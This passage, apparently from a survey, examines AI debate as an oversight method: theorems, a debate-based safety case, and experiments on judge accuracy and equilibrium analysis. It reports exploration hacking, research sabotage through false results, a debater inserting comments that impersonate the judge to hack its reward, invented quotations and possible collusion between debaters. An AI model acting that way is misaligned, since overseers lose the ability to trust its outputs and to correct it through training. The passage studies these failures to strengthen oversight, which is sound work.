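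Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the papers support a finding when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers she lists must then not support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding such a paper by picking at random from her list. If Alice instead claims that 50 of 99 papers support the finding, Bob can reject her argument as too sensitive, because a single wrongly listed paper would remove the majority.

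Over $d$ levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that is 1 in 64, and Bob would catch a lie with 99% probability over 293 repetitions. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking every branch over three levels would mean checking 970,299 items. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy on every individual question, not just on average. They also show that no protocol that can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts can do much better on this class of problems.

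All these theorems treat the judge's verdicts as correct, or as varying randomly around a value the debaters can predict. They don't cover a judge with a systematic bias. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that weak judges can't reliably settle complex adversarial disputes. Instead, it has the two AI advisers resolve their disagreement, or narrow it to a precise point for the judge to verify.

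### What a safety case needs from training

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

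1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share from rising too far.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The protocols address the second claim. The first is about training, and it could fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. A debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The game would then appear to be at equilibrium although a better response exists.

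Buhl and colleagues suggest several checks. One, which resembles an oracle step in PSRO, is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that training didn't miss an important response. But if Bob is a copy of the same model and withholds the same counterarguments, her reward will stay high even though those counterarguments could have lowered it. They say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and that their sketch doesn't currently support a strong argument for safety.

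Preventing dishonest answers may also not be enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters who are honest and obey the rules can still disclose undesirable information through the transcript.

### Equilibrium claims that simulation could test

Simulated debates can test whether the conclusions of a theorem about all possible strategies hold for particular models, judges and questions, but they can't check the theorem itself. Three claims are suitable for this kind of test.

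**Honesty is a best response.** An analyst could test this by holding Bob's strategy fixed and comparing an honest Alice with dishonest ones, using questions whose answers the analyst knows and the judge doesn't. The comparison matters more than the liar's win rate. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, a liar might win 63 of every 64 debates while an honest Alice wins every debate, so honesty would still be better. A liar with that win rate would have a 21% chance of winning 100 debates in a row. To test the dominant-strategy claim, the analyst must repeat the comparison with many different Bobs. For prover-estimator debate, the analyst must train a Bob against each Alice.

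Debate as an oversight method assumes that no dishonest strategy found by search does better than honesty. As in any empirical game, an equilibrium holds only for the strategies included. If an honest Alice wins 90% of debates whatever Bob does, and a plain lie wins at most 80%, then honesty is the equilibrium. It stops being one if someone adds an obfuscated lie that wins 95%. An oracle could look for such strategies, as in the PSRO loops for negotiation.

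In debate, the verdict is the training reward, so a lie that fools the judge really does win, whereas in the fruit game a judge's mistakes misstated what a trade was worth. The analyst should therefore keep strategies that rely on such lies in the payoff table, provided the simulated judge makes the same mistakes as the real one would.

Debate as an oversight method assumes that training reaches the equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues suggest training Bob further against a fixed Alice, which gives a lower bound on what he could still gain. Analysts could also save copies of both debaters at several stages of training and play them all against each other. If a late-stage Alice beats a late-stage Bob by lying but loses to an earlier Bob, the late-stage Bob has probably forgotten how to refute her, which a stable average reward wouldn't reveal.

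### When a search finds no winning lie

As with the oracle for negotiating tones, failing to find a winning dishonest strategy is little evidence that none exists if the search was weak. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists. If the search would find an existing strategy 95% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate to $0.025/0.525$, or about 5%. If it would find an existing strategy only 20% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate only to $0.4/0.9$, or about 44%.

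Obfuscated arguments are probably hard to find this way because each needs a chain of plausible subclaims suited to the question, and an oracle that proposes short instructions such as "be evasive" may never produce one. Honesty will also appear to win if the model is too weak to build such an argument, but a more capable debater might be able to.

Analysts can estimate the strength of a search by planting weaknesses and measuring how often the search finds them. They might use a judge who always accepts one type of false claim, or questions for which people have already written a successful obfuscated argument. If the search misses most of these, its failure to find weaknesses elsewhere is little evidence that none exist. If it finds most of them, that is only limited evidence that it would find unknown weaknesses, because planted ones may be easier to find.

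Searches for honest strategies can also fail. The prover-estimator theorem guarantees only that there exists an estimator, Bob, who keeps the reward of a dishonest prover, Alice, low. If training never produces such an estimator, the theorem may still be true, but training would continue to reward Alice for lying.

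## Measured debate strategies and the accuracy of the judge

The DeepMind team that used a solver to steer fruit traders also used one to steer debaters. In this third game, two PaLM 2 models argue for and against an everyday claim, such as that breakfast is the most important meal of the day or that summer is the best season. At each turn, the solver picks one of Aristotle's three modes of persuasion: *logos* (reason), *ethos* (the speaker's character or authority) or *pathos* (emotion). A language-model judge then scores the debate 0 or 1.

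### Reason, character and emotion

Over 200 generated games, Gemp and colleagues report a CFR gain of 0.106 and a NashConv of 0.024. The gain is roughly four times the NashConv, as in the other two games. Here the payoff scale is known, so the gain amounts to about one extra point in every ten debates for a player who follows the solver against an opponent who uses no particular style. As in the other games, some of the gain may be luck, because the team measured it on the same samples the solver used.

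As with the fruit traders' tones, the team checked whether a model could identify the style each message was written in. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Model that wrote and classified | Logos | Ethos | Pathos | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller PaLM 2 (100 messages) | 98% | 56% | 61% | 75% |
| Larger PaLM 2 (18,165 messages) | 96% | 37% | 32% | 47% |

Gemp and colleagues call the larger model's result surprising. Part of the gap comes from the mix of messages. If each style had made up a third of both samples, the totals would be 72% and 55%. The larger model's results for ethos and pathos are still close to guessing, and its 96% for logos is weak evidence of accuracy, because a classifier that always answered "logos" would score 100% on those messages. Since the same model wrote and classified the messages, the test can't show whether it wrote poor emotional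 appeals or failed to recognise good ones.

In the printed examples of ethos, the model argued from authority by claiming to be a mother of four in one debate and to have a PhD in economics in another. A judge who reads only the debate can't check such claims, and if they help win debates, the solver will recommend more of them.

The equilibrium therefore shows how to win this judge's vote. It doesn't show whether the true side tends to win, because most topics have no true side. A few, such as whether television is the leading cause of violence, are closer to questions of fact, but the game has no correct answer on record for those either. The team compared its judge with known payoffs only in fruit trading and scheduling.

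### Debates about a hidden story

To test whether debate leads a judge to the correct answer, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. Many early experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters can read the text, while the judge sees only the parts they quote. The usual baseline is *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

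Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two copies of a model each defend one of two possible answers. Compared with judging without help, debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. The team then made the debaters more persuasive, for instance by sampling several arguments and keeping the one that a judge model rated highest. Judges became more accurate, because the extra persuasiveness helped the correct side more than the incorrect one.

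In consultancy, more persuasive models made judges less accurate. But according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that comparison is flawed because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If it believed right and wrong consultants equally often, it would have been correct only half the time.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a better-calibrated judge and also trained the debaters, using a method that teaches a model to prefer the more successful of two speeches. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, but training consultants produced no such gain.

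Debaters who can quote a story the judge can't see may help mainly by finding the relevant passage. A 2024 DeepMind study led by Zachary Kenton removed this advantage in tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate had a smaller lead over consultancy and didn't consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly.

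### When the judge can see the evidence

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for these mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their debates, a stronger model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second copy of that model agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges the solution. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions so that a judge can't do well by approving everything.

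Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to separate these conditions from general ability. Their critic is also not a true opponent, since it may agree with the proposer and both can win.

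The gains came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument neither helped nor hurt.

The largest recent experiment with human judges is by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. The team also tested model judges, and the rows for models below come from runs in which nobody gave the judge a prior belief:

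| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Gemma's accuracy fell from nearly 75% to slightly below 50%.

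The human result is encouraging but less certain than the 16-point rise suggests. The debate group happened to start below 50%, while the consultancy group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, so the two groups ended only about 9 points apart. The percentages imply 92 and 80 participants, which gives this difference a standard error of nearly 8 points.

Combining several people's verdicts seems to help. When the team grouped the human judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

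An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), also found that people benefit from debate. Participants with differing beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% with debate and fell by 1.3% with consultancy. The results for model judges were more favourable than those of Carro and colleagues. Models that played particular people, with matching backgrounds and beliefs, were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. How well a model judges a debate evidently depends on the model, the questions and the beliefs in its prompt.

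### Debaters trained to win

In most of these experiments, the debaters are ordinary chat models prompted to debate. If debate is used to shape a model's behaviour, the model will instead train on the judge's verdicts and have many chances to find the judge's weaknesses.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran debate training on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who argued that it was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

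| What determines Alice's reward | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| A judge who reads only her solution | 72.6% |
| A judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

The difference in peak accuracy is small, and the larger benefit came later in training. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training she did this in almost every solution. With Bob in the game, her accuracy stayed near its peak.

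In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the team capped them at 150 words or fewer. With a deliberately weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but after training on the reward he was just as hostile as under a prompt that told him to attack. This matters for payoff tables whose strategies are prompts, because a debater labelled "honest" may stop being honest once training rewards it for winning.

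The team also trained Bob separately, using the true answers. He learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict, so a debater can lose even when it knows the truth.

Other training experiments have been less successful. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which the proposer's accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which one side bets against the other's probabilities. They carefully designed the rewards to match the theory, but found that its assumptions, including that each player finds an approximate best response, systematically failed to hold.

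### Persuasiveness and truth

A simple formula shows why more persuasive models can make a judge either more or less accurate. Suppose a lone persuader convinces the judge with probability $a$ when its claim is true and $b$ when it is false, and half of its claims are true. The judge is right after accepting a true claim or rejecting a false one, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 (1-b) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 (a-b)$$

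The judge's accuracy depends only on the *truth advantage*, $a-b$. If a persuader convinces the judge of 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, the judge is right 60% of the time. If practice raises those figures to 90% and 85%, the persuader is far more convincing, but the judge is right only 52.5% of the time.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found a smaller truth advantage for language models than for human persuaders, and suggests that the advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had outdone even champion debaters at persuasion, so this is already a concern for anyone who relies on a single AI adviser. In a debate, both sides are equally skilled, so the result depends on whether that skill helps a truthful debater more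 than a liar. Khan and colleagues found that it helped the truthful debater more when the debaters could quote from a story hidden from the judge.

A model's beliefs may also affect the judge's accuracy. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found what its title states. This tendency helps whichever side the model believes, so when both debaters are copies of a mistaken model, the false side has an advantage in every debate on that question. Good results on questions the debaters understand may therefore not carry over to questions they get wrong.

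In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues studied how the results of four oversight games change with ability. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate was the most successful of the four at a given gap in ability, but success in all four declined as the overseen system became stronger. They also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, which would violate the assumption that the game is zero-sum.

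### Accuracy at equilibrium

A judge's accuracy depends on how the two sides argue, so a single figure can mislead. In this invented example, each debater can rely on evidence or on rhetoric, and the numbers show how often the true side wins:

| True side uses | False side uses evidence | False side uses rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 80% | 60% |
| Rhetoric | 70% | 55% |

The true side does better with evidence whichever strategy the false side uses, and the false side does better with rhetoric whichever strategy the true side uses. At equilibrium, the true side therefore uses evidence, the false side uses rhetoric, and the judge is right 60% of the time. A simple average over the four pairings gives an accuracy of 66%, but the debaters wouldn't choose all four equally often.

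Experiments in which both debaters receive the same instructions would miss this pairing. The judge's accuracy would be 80% if those instructions called for evidence and 55% if they called for rhetoric. If the judge would be right 62% of the time without debate, the evidence-only experiment would show an 18-point improvement, although at equilibrium debate makes the judge slightly less accurate.

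The equilibrium also depends on whether the debaters know which answer is true. In the calculation above, they do. If they don't, each must choose a style without knowing which side it is on. A debater who uses rhetoric against evidence wins 70% of the time if its answer is true and 40% if it is false, or 55% on average. The other averages follow in the same way:

| Own style | Other uses evidence | Other uses rhetoric |
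|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 50% | 45% |
| Rhetoric | 55% | 50% |

Rhetoric now wins more often against either style, so both debaters use it, and the judge's accuracy falls to 55%. A test on questions the debaters can answer could therefore overstate how well debate would work on questions they can't.

The result changes again if one side discovers a new strategy. Suppose the false side learns to invent sources, and against this strategy the true side wins 50% of debates with evidence and 65% with rhetoric, perhaps by ridiculing the sources. If both sides know which answer is true, then in the new equilibrium the true side uses evidence and rhetoric equally often, while the false side uses rhetoric three quarters of the time and invented sources otherwise. The judge's accuracy drops from 60% to 57.5%.

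In a zero-sum game, adding a strategy for the false side can never raise the judge's accuracy at equilibrium, and adding one for the true side can never lower it. An analyst who searches harder for good lies than for good honest arguments will therefore make debate look worse than it is, and one who does the opposite will make it look better than it is.

### An experiment that would measure it

Measuring accuracy at equilibrium would take a version of PSRO in which the payoffs come from debates with known answers:

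1. Collect questions whose answers the analyst knows and the judge doesn't, and record how often the judge is right without a debate.
2. Write a short list of strategies for the true side and another for the false side.
3. Run the PSRO loop on the two lists, using the true side's win rate over many questions as the payoff and searching equally hard for both sides.
4. Run the final mixtures on new questions, and report the judge's accuracy there alongside the figure from step 1.

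There appears to be no published study that does all of this, although several have done parts of it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the theory of regret to debate in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*. They show that a player can keep regret low in a game with a very large number of possible messages if an oracle can find best responses to slightly randomised feedback. In small debate experiments, adding such noise improved the outcome in some settings. They wanted to test whether the noise raises judge accuracy, which is a narrower question than how accurate a judge would be at equilibrium.

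Kenton and colleagues played copies of their trained debaters, Alice and Bob, from different stages of training against each other. The win rates became fairly stable after about 40% of training, with no clear cycles. But each copy faced only opponents from the same stage or from 5% of training earlier or later, so these matches could have missed a slower cycle.

The closest match is by Arcadia Alignment, a research group, in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one. A weaker model judged every pairing, which produced a small game tree with known answers. The team then made both players stronger by *best-of-n* selection, meaning that a player draws $n$ texts at random from its pool and keeps the one with the highest score. From a pool of $N$ texts, the chance of ending up with the one ranked $r$ (where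 $r = N$ is the best) is

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 texts and $n = 10$, the best text is chosen 18% of the time instead of 2%. The team applied this selection first to the critiques of each solution, then to the solutions, based on how well each held up against its critiques. As $n$ grows, both players approach the exact equilibrium of the sampled tree.

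When a solution had to convince only the judge, stronger selection lowered accuracy on programming problems while the win rate rose. Adding a critic removed this effect. Making the critic stronger had no detectable effect on average, but with only 28 questions, a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

One winning critique shows why win rates aren't a reliable measure of argument quality. It attacked a solution that used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a branching network. The critic tested the formula on a centre point with two branches of one step each, said that the answer should be 4, and noted that the formula gives 6. The judge gave the solution no chance of being right. The correct answer is 5, so both the formula and the critic were wrong.

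Arcadia Alignment measured how often the selected solution was correct, but not the judge's accuracy. Each of its strategies is a text written for one question, so they can't show whether a general approach, such as inventing sources, would keep winning on other questions. The 100 pairs of statements from Carro and colleagues would suit that test because each pair has a known true side and the team has published its data and code. An analyst could give the two debaters different instructions, fill in the payoff table and let an oracle add new instructions for both debaters.

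## Cost, sampling error and transfer to new opponents

Filling in a payoff table for debates would take thousands of simulated debates, and each instruction the oracle adds would require more. All methods that use free text share this problem. More computing power would allow larger trees and tables, but it wouldn't show whether the list of strategies is complete, which equilibrium the other side expects, or whether people behave like the simulated players.

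### How trees and tables grow

In DeepMind's fruit game, a player chooses among four tones. With two seeds per tone, each message can take eight forms, so a conversation of $n$ messages has $8^n$ possible endings. The model has to generate every message in the tree, and the judge has to evaluate every ending.

If each call to a model reads 1,000 tokens (word-pieces) and writes 100, it costs \$0.003, assuming round rates of \$2 per million tokens read and \$10 per million written. Actual prices differ widely between models.

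| Messages in the conversation | Endings | Messages to write | Cost of one tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 72 | \$0.41 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 4,680 | \$26 |
| 6 | 262,144 | 299,592 | \$1,690 |
| 10 | 1,073,741,824 | 1.2 billion | \$6.9 million |

The DeepMind team averaged its results over 200 games of each type. At these rates, 200 trees would cost about \$82 if each had two messages and \$337,000 if each had six. Gemp and colleagues call the steps of their dialogue games extremely expensive. More seeds would represent the model's behaviour better, but with ten seeds instead of two, a six-message tree would have 4 billion endings.

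A payoff table avoids this growth, because a ten-message conversation takes ten calls however many other conversations were possible. But the table grows with the number of strategies and players. If $n$ interchangeable players choose from $s$ strategies, the number of different combinations, or *profiles*, is

$$\binom{n+s-1}{n}$$

The nine agents in the Michigan bargaining study form 45 pairs, counting each agent paired with itself, and a tenth agent would add ten more. With 20 strategies and five players there are 42,504 profiles, and a 21st strategy would add 10,626. If the players had different roles, so that it mattered who used which strategy, the original 20 strategies would give 3.2 million profiles.

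### How many plays each payoff needs

*Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and $\bar X$ is the average of $n$ independent plays with true mean $\mu$, then

$$\Pr\big(|\bar X - \mu| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

A table of nine agents has 81 payoffs, one for each agent against each possible opponent. The chance that at least one of them is off by $\epsilon$ or more is at most 81 times the limit for a single payoff. To get all 81 within 0.05 with 95% confidence, an analyst sets $162\,e^{-2n(0.05)^2} = 0.05$, which gives

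$$n = \frac{\ln 3240}{0.005} \approx 1{,}620$$

That makes about 73,000 negotiations for the 45 pairs. Smithline and colleagues used about 200 settings per pair, or 9,000 negotiations. With 200 plays per pair, the inequality guarantees that every estimated payoff is within 0.14 of its true value. Since regret can be twice the largest payoff error, an exact equilibrium of the estimated table could have a true regret of up to 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the larger sample.

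The Michigan sample may still have been large enough, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which every payoff is either 0 or 1. If single payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.2, the usual normal approximation would put all 81 averages within 0.05 of their true values after only 200 plays each.

The Michigan team used bootstrapping, which estimates sampling error by resampling the observed results. Resampling can't produce an outcome that never occurred in the data. A disastrous deal that happens on average once in 500 negotiations has a 67% chance of being absent from a sample of 200, and the bootstrap estimate would then leave out that risk.

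If each Michigan negotiation had ten messages, and the model read 1,500 tokens and wrote 300 for each message, the study's 9,000 negotiations would have used 135 million input tokens and 27 million output tokens, costing \$540 at the same rates. The sample that Hoeffding's inequality requires would cost about \$4,400. A reasoning model that wrote 3,000 tokens before each offer would raise the cost of the original negotiations to about \$3,200.

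Two-player tables are therefore affordable. With 20 strategies and five players, reaching the same accuracy would take about 3,150 plays of each profile, or 134 million conversations. These would cost about \$8 million even if a five-player conversation cost no more than a two-player one. Nearly all of the increase comes from the number of profiles, because the plays needed per profile grow only with the logarithm of the number of payoffs. Halving the error, by contrast, takes four times as many plays.

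### What the remedies give up

The CFR solver in the DeepMind experiments works through the whole tree on every pass, whereas *Monte Carlo CFR* samples part of it. In one common version, the solver tries all of one player's instructions but draws a single instruction for the opponent and a single seed for each message. For the player who speaks first in a six-message conversation, a pass then reaches $4^3 = 64$ endings and needs 168 messages instead of 299,592. The regrets from one pass are noisy, so the solver needs many more passes, and it learns slowly about replies that the opponent rarely gives. Gemp and colleagues expect dialogue trees to need better algorithms of this kind than now exist.

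With sampling, the analyst still needs to use a few fixed seeds. CFR keeps running totals of regret at each information state, which build up only if the solver returns to the same state. If every pass drew new seeds, almost every conversation would be new after the first message.

Summarising the conversation avoids this problem. Suppose the solver records only the turn number, the latest offer on a five-point scale and whether the other side has refused anything yet. A six-message conversation then has at most $6 \times 5 \times 2 = 60$ situations, each shared by thousands of different conversations. But a player must respond the same way to conversations that may call for different replies, such as one where a buyer refuses because they can't pay more and one where the buyer is bluffing.

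A summary may also omit the player's own earlier moves. A player who always remembers these has *perfect recall*, which the standard guarantee for CFR assumes. Gemp and colleagues therefore keep each player's past instructions in the tree, and they note that games without perfect recall can take much more computation to solve.

An analyst can save money by leaving most of the payoff table empty. In the game with 20 strategies and five players, to test whether everyone using one strategy is an equilibrium, the analyst needs only that profile and the 19 in which one player deviates, or 20 of the 42,504 profiles. Testing a mixture of two strategies takes 96. The analyst can therefore guess an equilibrium from a few plays, simulate the deviations from it, and use the remaining plays on the closest comparisons. This can confirm one equilibrium, but it gives no information about others in the empty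 part of the table.

The analyst can also fill the empty cells with predictions from a statistical model fitted to the payoffs sampled so far. This works when similar strategies earn similar payoffs, as with auction bidders who offer 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 of a good's value. Prompts have no such scale, and changing one word may change a negotiation completely. A solver also tends to select strategies whose payoffs the statistical model overestimates, just as it tends to select those that a judge overrates. The analyst should at least simulate the strategies that the solver selects.

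### A tree that grows only where it matters

*Tree-exploiting PSRO* combines the short list of strategies in a payoff table with a tree that represents each turn separately. Suppose two seller strategies open with the same offer and differ only after a refusal. A payoff table puts their plays in separate cells, but in a tree they share the opening branch, so plays of either strategy improve the estimate of how buyers respond to the offer. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* explains that when a new best response leads play along an existing path, the new samples also improve the old estimates on that path.

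Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025), in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, keep the game tree small in two ways. First, each branch represents a whole neural-network policy that a player follows until its next decision point in the tree. Second, they add the oracle's new policy at only $M$ information states per player. Adding it everywhere would have produced 3,000 to 4,000 information states after five rounds.

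The method picks the $M$ places at random, favouring those with the largest expected gain, which is the improvement in payoff at a place multiplied by the chance that play reaches it. An improvement of 2 at a place that play reaches 10% of the time counts as 0.2, less than an improvement of 0.5 at the start of the game.

Konicki and colleagues tested this on a bargaining game with five to seven items, private outside offers and up to five rounds. The tree version came closer to equilibrium than ordinary PSRO even with $M = 1$, and $M = 4$ and $M = 8$ did better than 1, 2 or 16. Each PSRO iteration used a fixed 100 simulated games to estimate payoffs, so a larger tree covered more possibilities but had less data for each.

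The players in these tests exchanged structured offers rather than sentences. Training each neural policy takes many games on top of those used to estimate payoffs, and these games take little compute only because no language model has to write them. Nobody appears to have tried the method on free conversation, where a prompt could replace the neural policy on each branch.

### What more computing can't settle

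With unlimited computing power, an analyst could estimate the payoffs for every listed strategy exactly and still not know which strategies are missing. A short list would be enough if every possible strategy had a close substitute on it, with a payoff at most $\delta$ lower against any opponent. No player could then gain more than $\delta$ by deviating from an equilibrium of the payoff table. But nobody knows how to calculate $\delta$ for prompts.

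Gemp and colleagues compare a finite list of strategies to a mesh laid over a continuous strategy space. They cite a 2023 result that loops like PSRO can find approximate local equilibria in continuous games. In a local equilibrium, no player can gain from a small change of strategy, but a negotiator can make a large change, such as switching from haggling to bluffing, in one message.

Exact payoffs also do not determine which equilibrium to use. All three equilibria of the firm-or-soft game have zero regret, so more simulation cannot help the analyst choose between them. The same is true of the many equilibria in the game for rating chat models. A selection rule such as maximum entropy can give the analyst one equilibrium to report, but it predicts an opponent's play only if the opponent follows the same rule.

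A tree can at least rule out equilibria that depend on empty threats. In the Michigan example, suppose Ana and Ben each know what the items are worth to the other. Ana demands the desk and one lamp, which would give her 80 and Ben 60, and threatens to walk away from any counter-offer. If Ben believes her, he accepts, because he would get only 36 if she left. This is a Nash equilibrium, since Ana never has to carry out the threat. But if Ben countered by offering her the desk and keeping the lamps, she would earn 63 by accepting and 36 by leaving, so she would accept.

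A *subgame perfect equilibrium* excludes such threats by requiring equilibrium play in every self-contained part of the tree, including parts that play never reaches. Konicki and colleagues found that, at the two best settings of $M$, the oracle made faster progress in the bargaining game when it trained against this kind of equilibrium. They suggest this may be because strategies with empty threats are especially easy to exploit, which makes them poor opponents to train against. Several equilibria may still meet this requirement.

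An equilibrium strategy may also do badly against an opponent who isn't playing the equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, it guarantees at least the game's value against anyone, but the firm-or-soft game offers no such guarantee. A negotiator who is firm half the time expects 3 in the mixed equilibrium but only 1 against an opponent who is always firm. Always being soft would guarantee at least 2. A company that can't predict whom its customers will negotiate against may therefore prefer a cautious strategy to the equilibrium one.

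A payoff table goes out of date when a company updates a model used to produce it. If the model behind three of nine agents changes, 24 of the 45 pairs need new negotiations. If the judge changes, it has to score every negotiation again. If one model writes all the messages and that model changes, the analyst has to start again. An oracle might also find different strategies against the new version than it found against the old one.

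### Do results transfer to other models and to people?

The evidence on transfer between models is mixed. Advice from DeepMind's imitation network was useful in new fruit trades, but the opponents were still PaLM 2. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a buyer against a fixed Qwen3 seller, and its reward fell by nearly half when GPT-5.4 was the seller.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* compared models with different ratings on a public leaderboard, and also varied the number of agents (up to ten) and the degree of competition. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of ratings spanned by current leading models. Upgrading one side's assistant could therefore turn a fair division into a lopsided one, even if the prompts stayed the same.

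People are harder to test against because nobody can simulate them thousands of times. *LLM Rationalis?* compared human negotiators with four leading language models, using numeric offers and ordinary language, with and without details of the market. It fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers and measured when concessions came and how rigid they were. People adapted smoothly to the situation and to what they inferred about the other side. The models started from extreme positions within the range of possible deals and aimed for fixed points, regardless of which side had more bargaining power.

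Similar average payoffs don't show that people and models would react alike to a new strategy. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people, language models and statistical agents traded coloured chips with private values under identical rules. People and language models gained similar amounts with different strategies. The paper cites a 1983 theorem that helps explain why strategies can differ in this way. When traders have private values, no set of rules can both ensure every worthwhile trade and make honesty each trader's best policy, so negotiators have to balance their own gain against the risk of losing a deal.

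This could lead a solver to recommend a poor strategy. In an invented example, a player can offer an even split of 100, which everyone accepts, or demand 60. If simulated opponents accept the demand 90% of the time, it earns 54 on average, so the solver recommends it over the even split, which earns 50. If people accept the demand only 40% of the time, it earns 24. One hundred negotiations with people would be enough to reveal a difference this large, so an analyst could build the table with models and test only the recommended strategies on people. A smaller difference would need a larger, more expensive test.

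Gemp and colleagues themselves leave open whether language models are realistic enough to support conclusions about real interactions.

### When one model advises many players

An ordinary equilibrium assumes that one player can change strategy while everyone else carries on as before. That assumption fails when a company changes the instructions of an assistant that millions of people use, because some of those people will negotiate with each other. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case with a mathematical model in which a few AI providers each advise a share of the population. Clients meet at random and follow their provider's advice, and each provider tries to maximise its clients' total payoff.

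If each provider advises only one side, such as buyers but never sellers, the overall outcomes are the same as in the original game. New equilibria can appear when a provider advises both sides. The paper's main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players get −2 each if both cooperate and −4 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −5 and the defector 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so independent players both defect.

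Now suppose one provider advises 90% of the clients on each side and the other advises 10%. If the small provider tells its clients to defect, the large one has these options:

| Large provider's advice | Average payoff of its clients |
|---|---|
| Both sides cooperate | $0.9(-2) + 0.1(-5) = -2.3$ |
| One side cooperates, the other defects | $0.9(-2.5) + 0.1(-4.5) = -2.7$ |
| Both sides defect | $0.9(-4) + 0.1(-4) = -4.0$ |

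The large provider does best by recommending cooperation, because its clients mostly meet each other. The small provider's clients mostly meet cooperators, so it does best by recommending defection, and its clients average $0.9(0) + 0.1(-4) = -0.4$. With these payoffs, this pair of recommendations is an equilibrium whenever the large provider has at least 60% of the clients.

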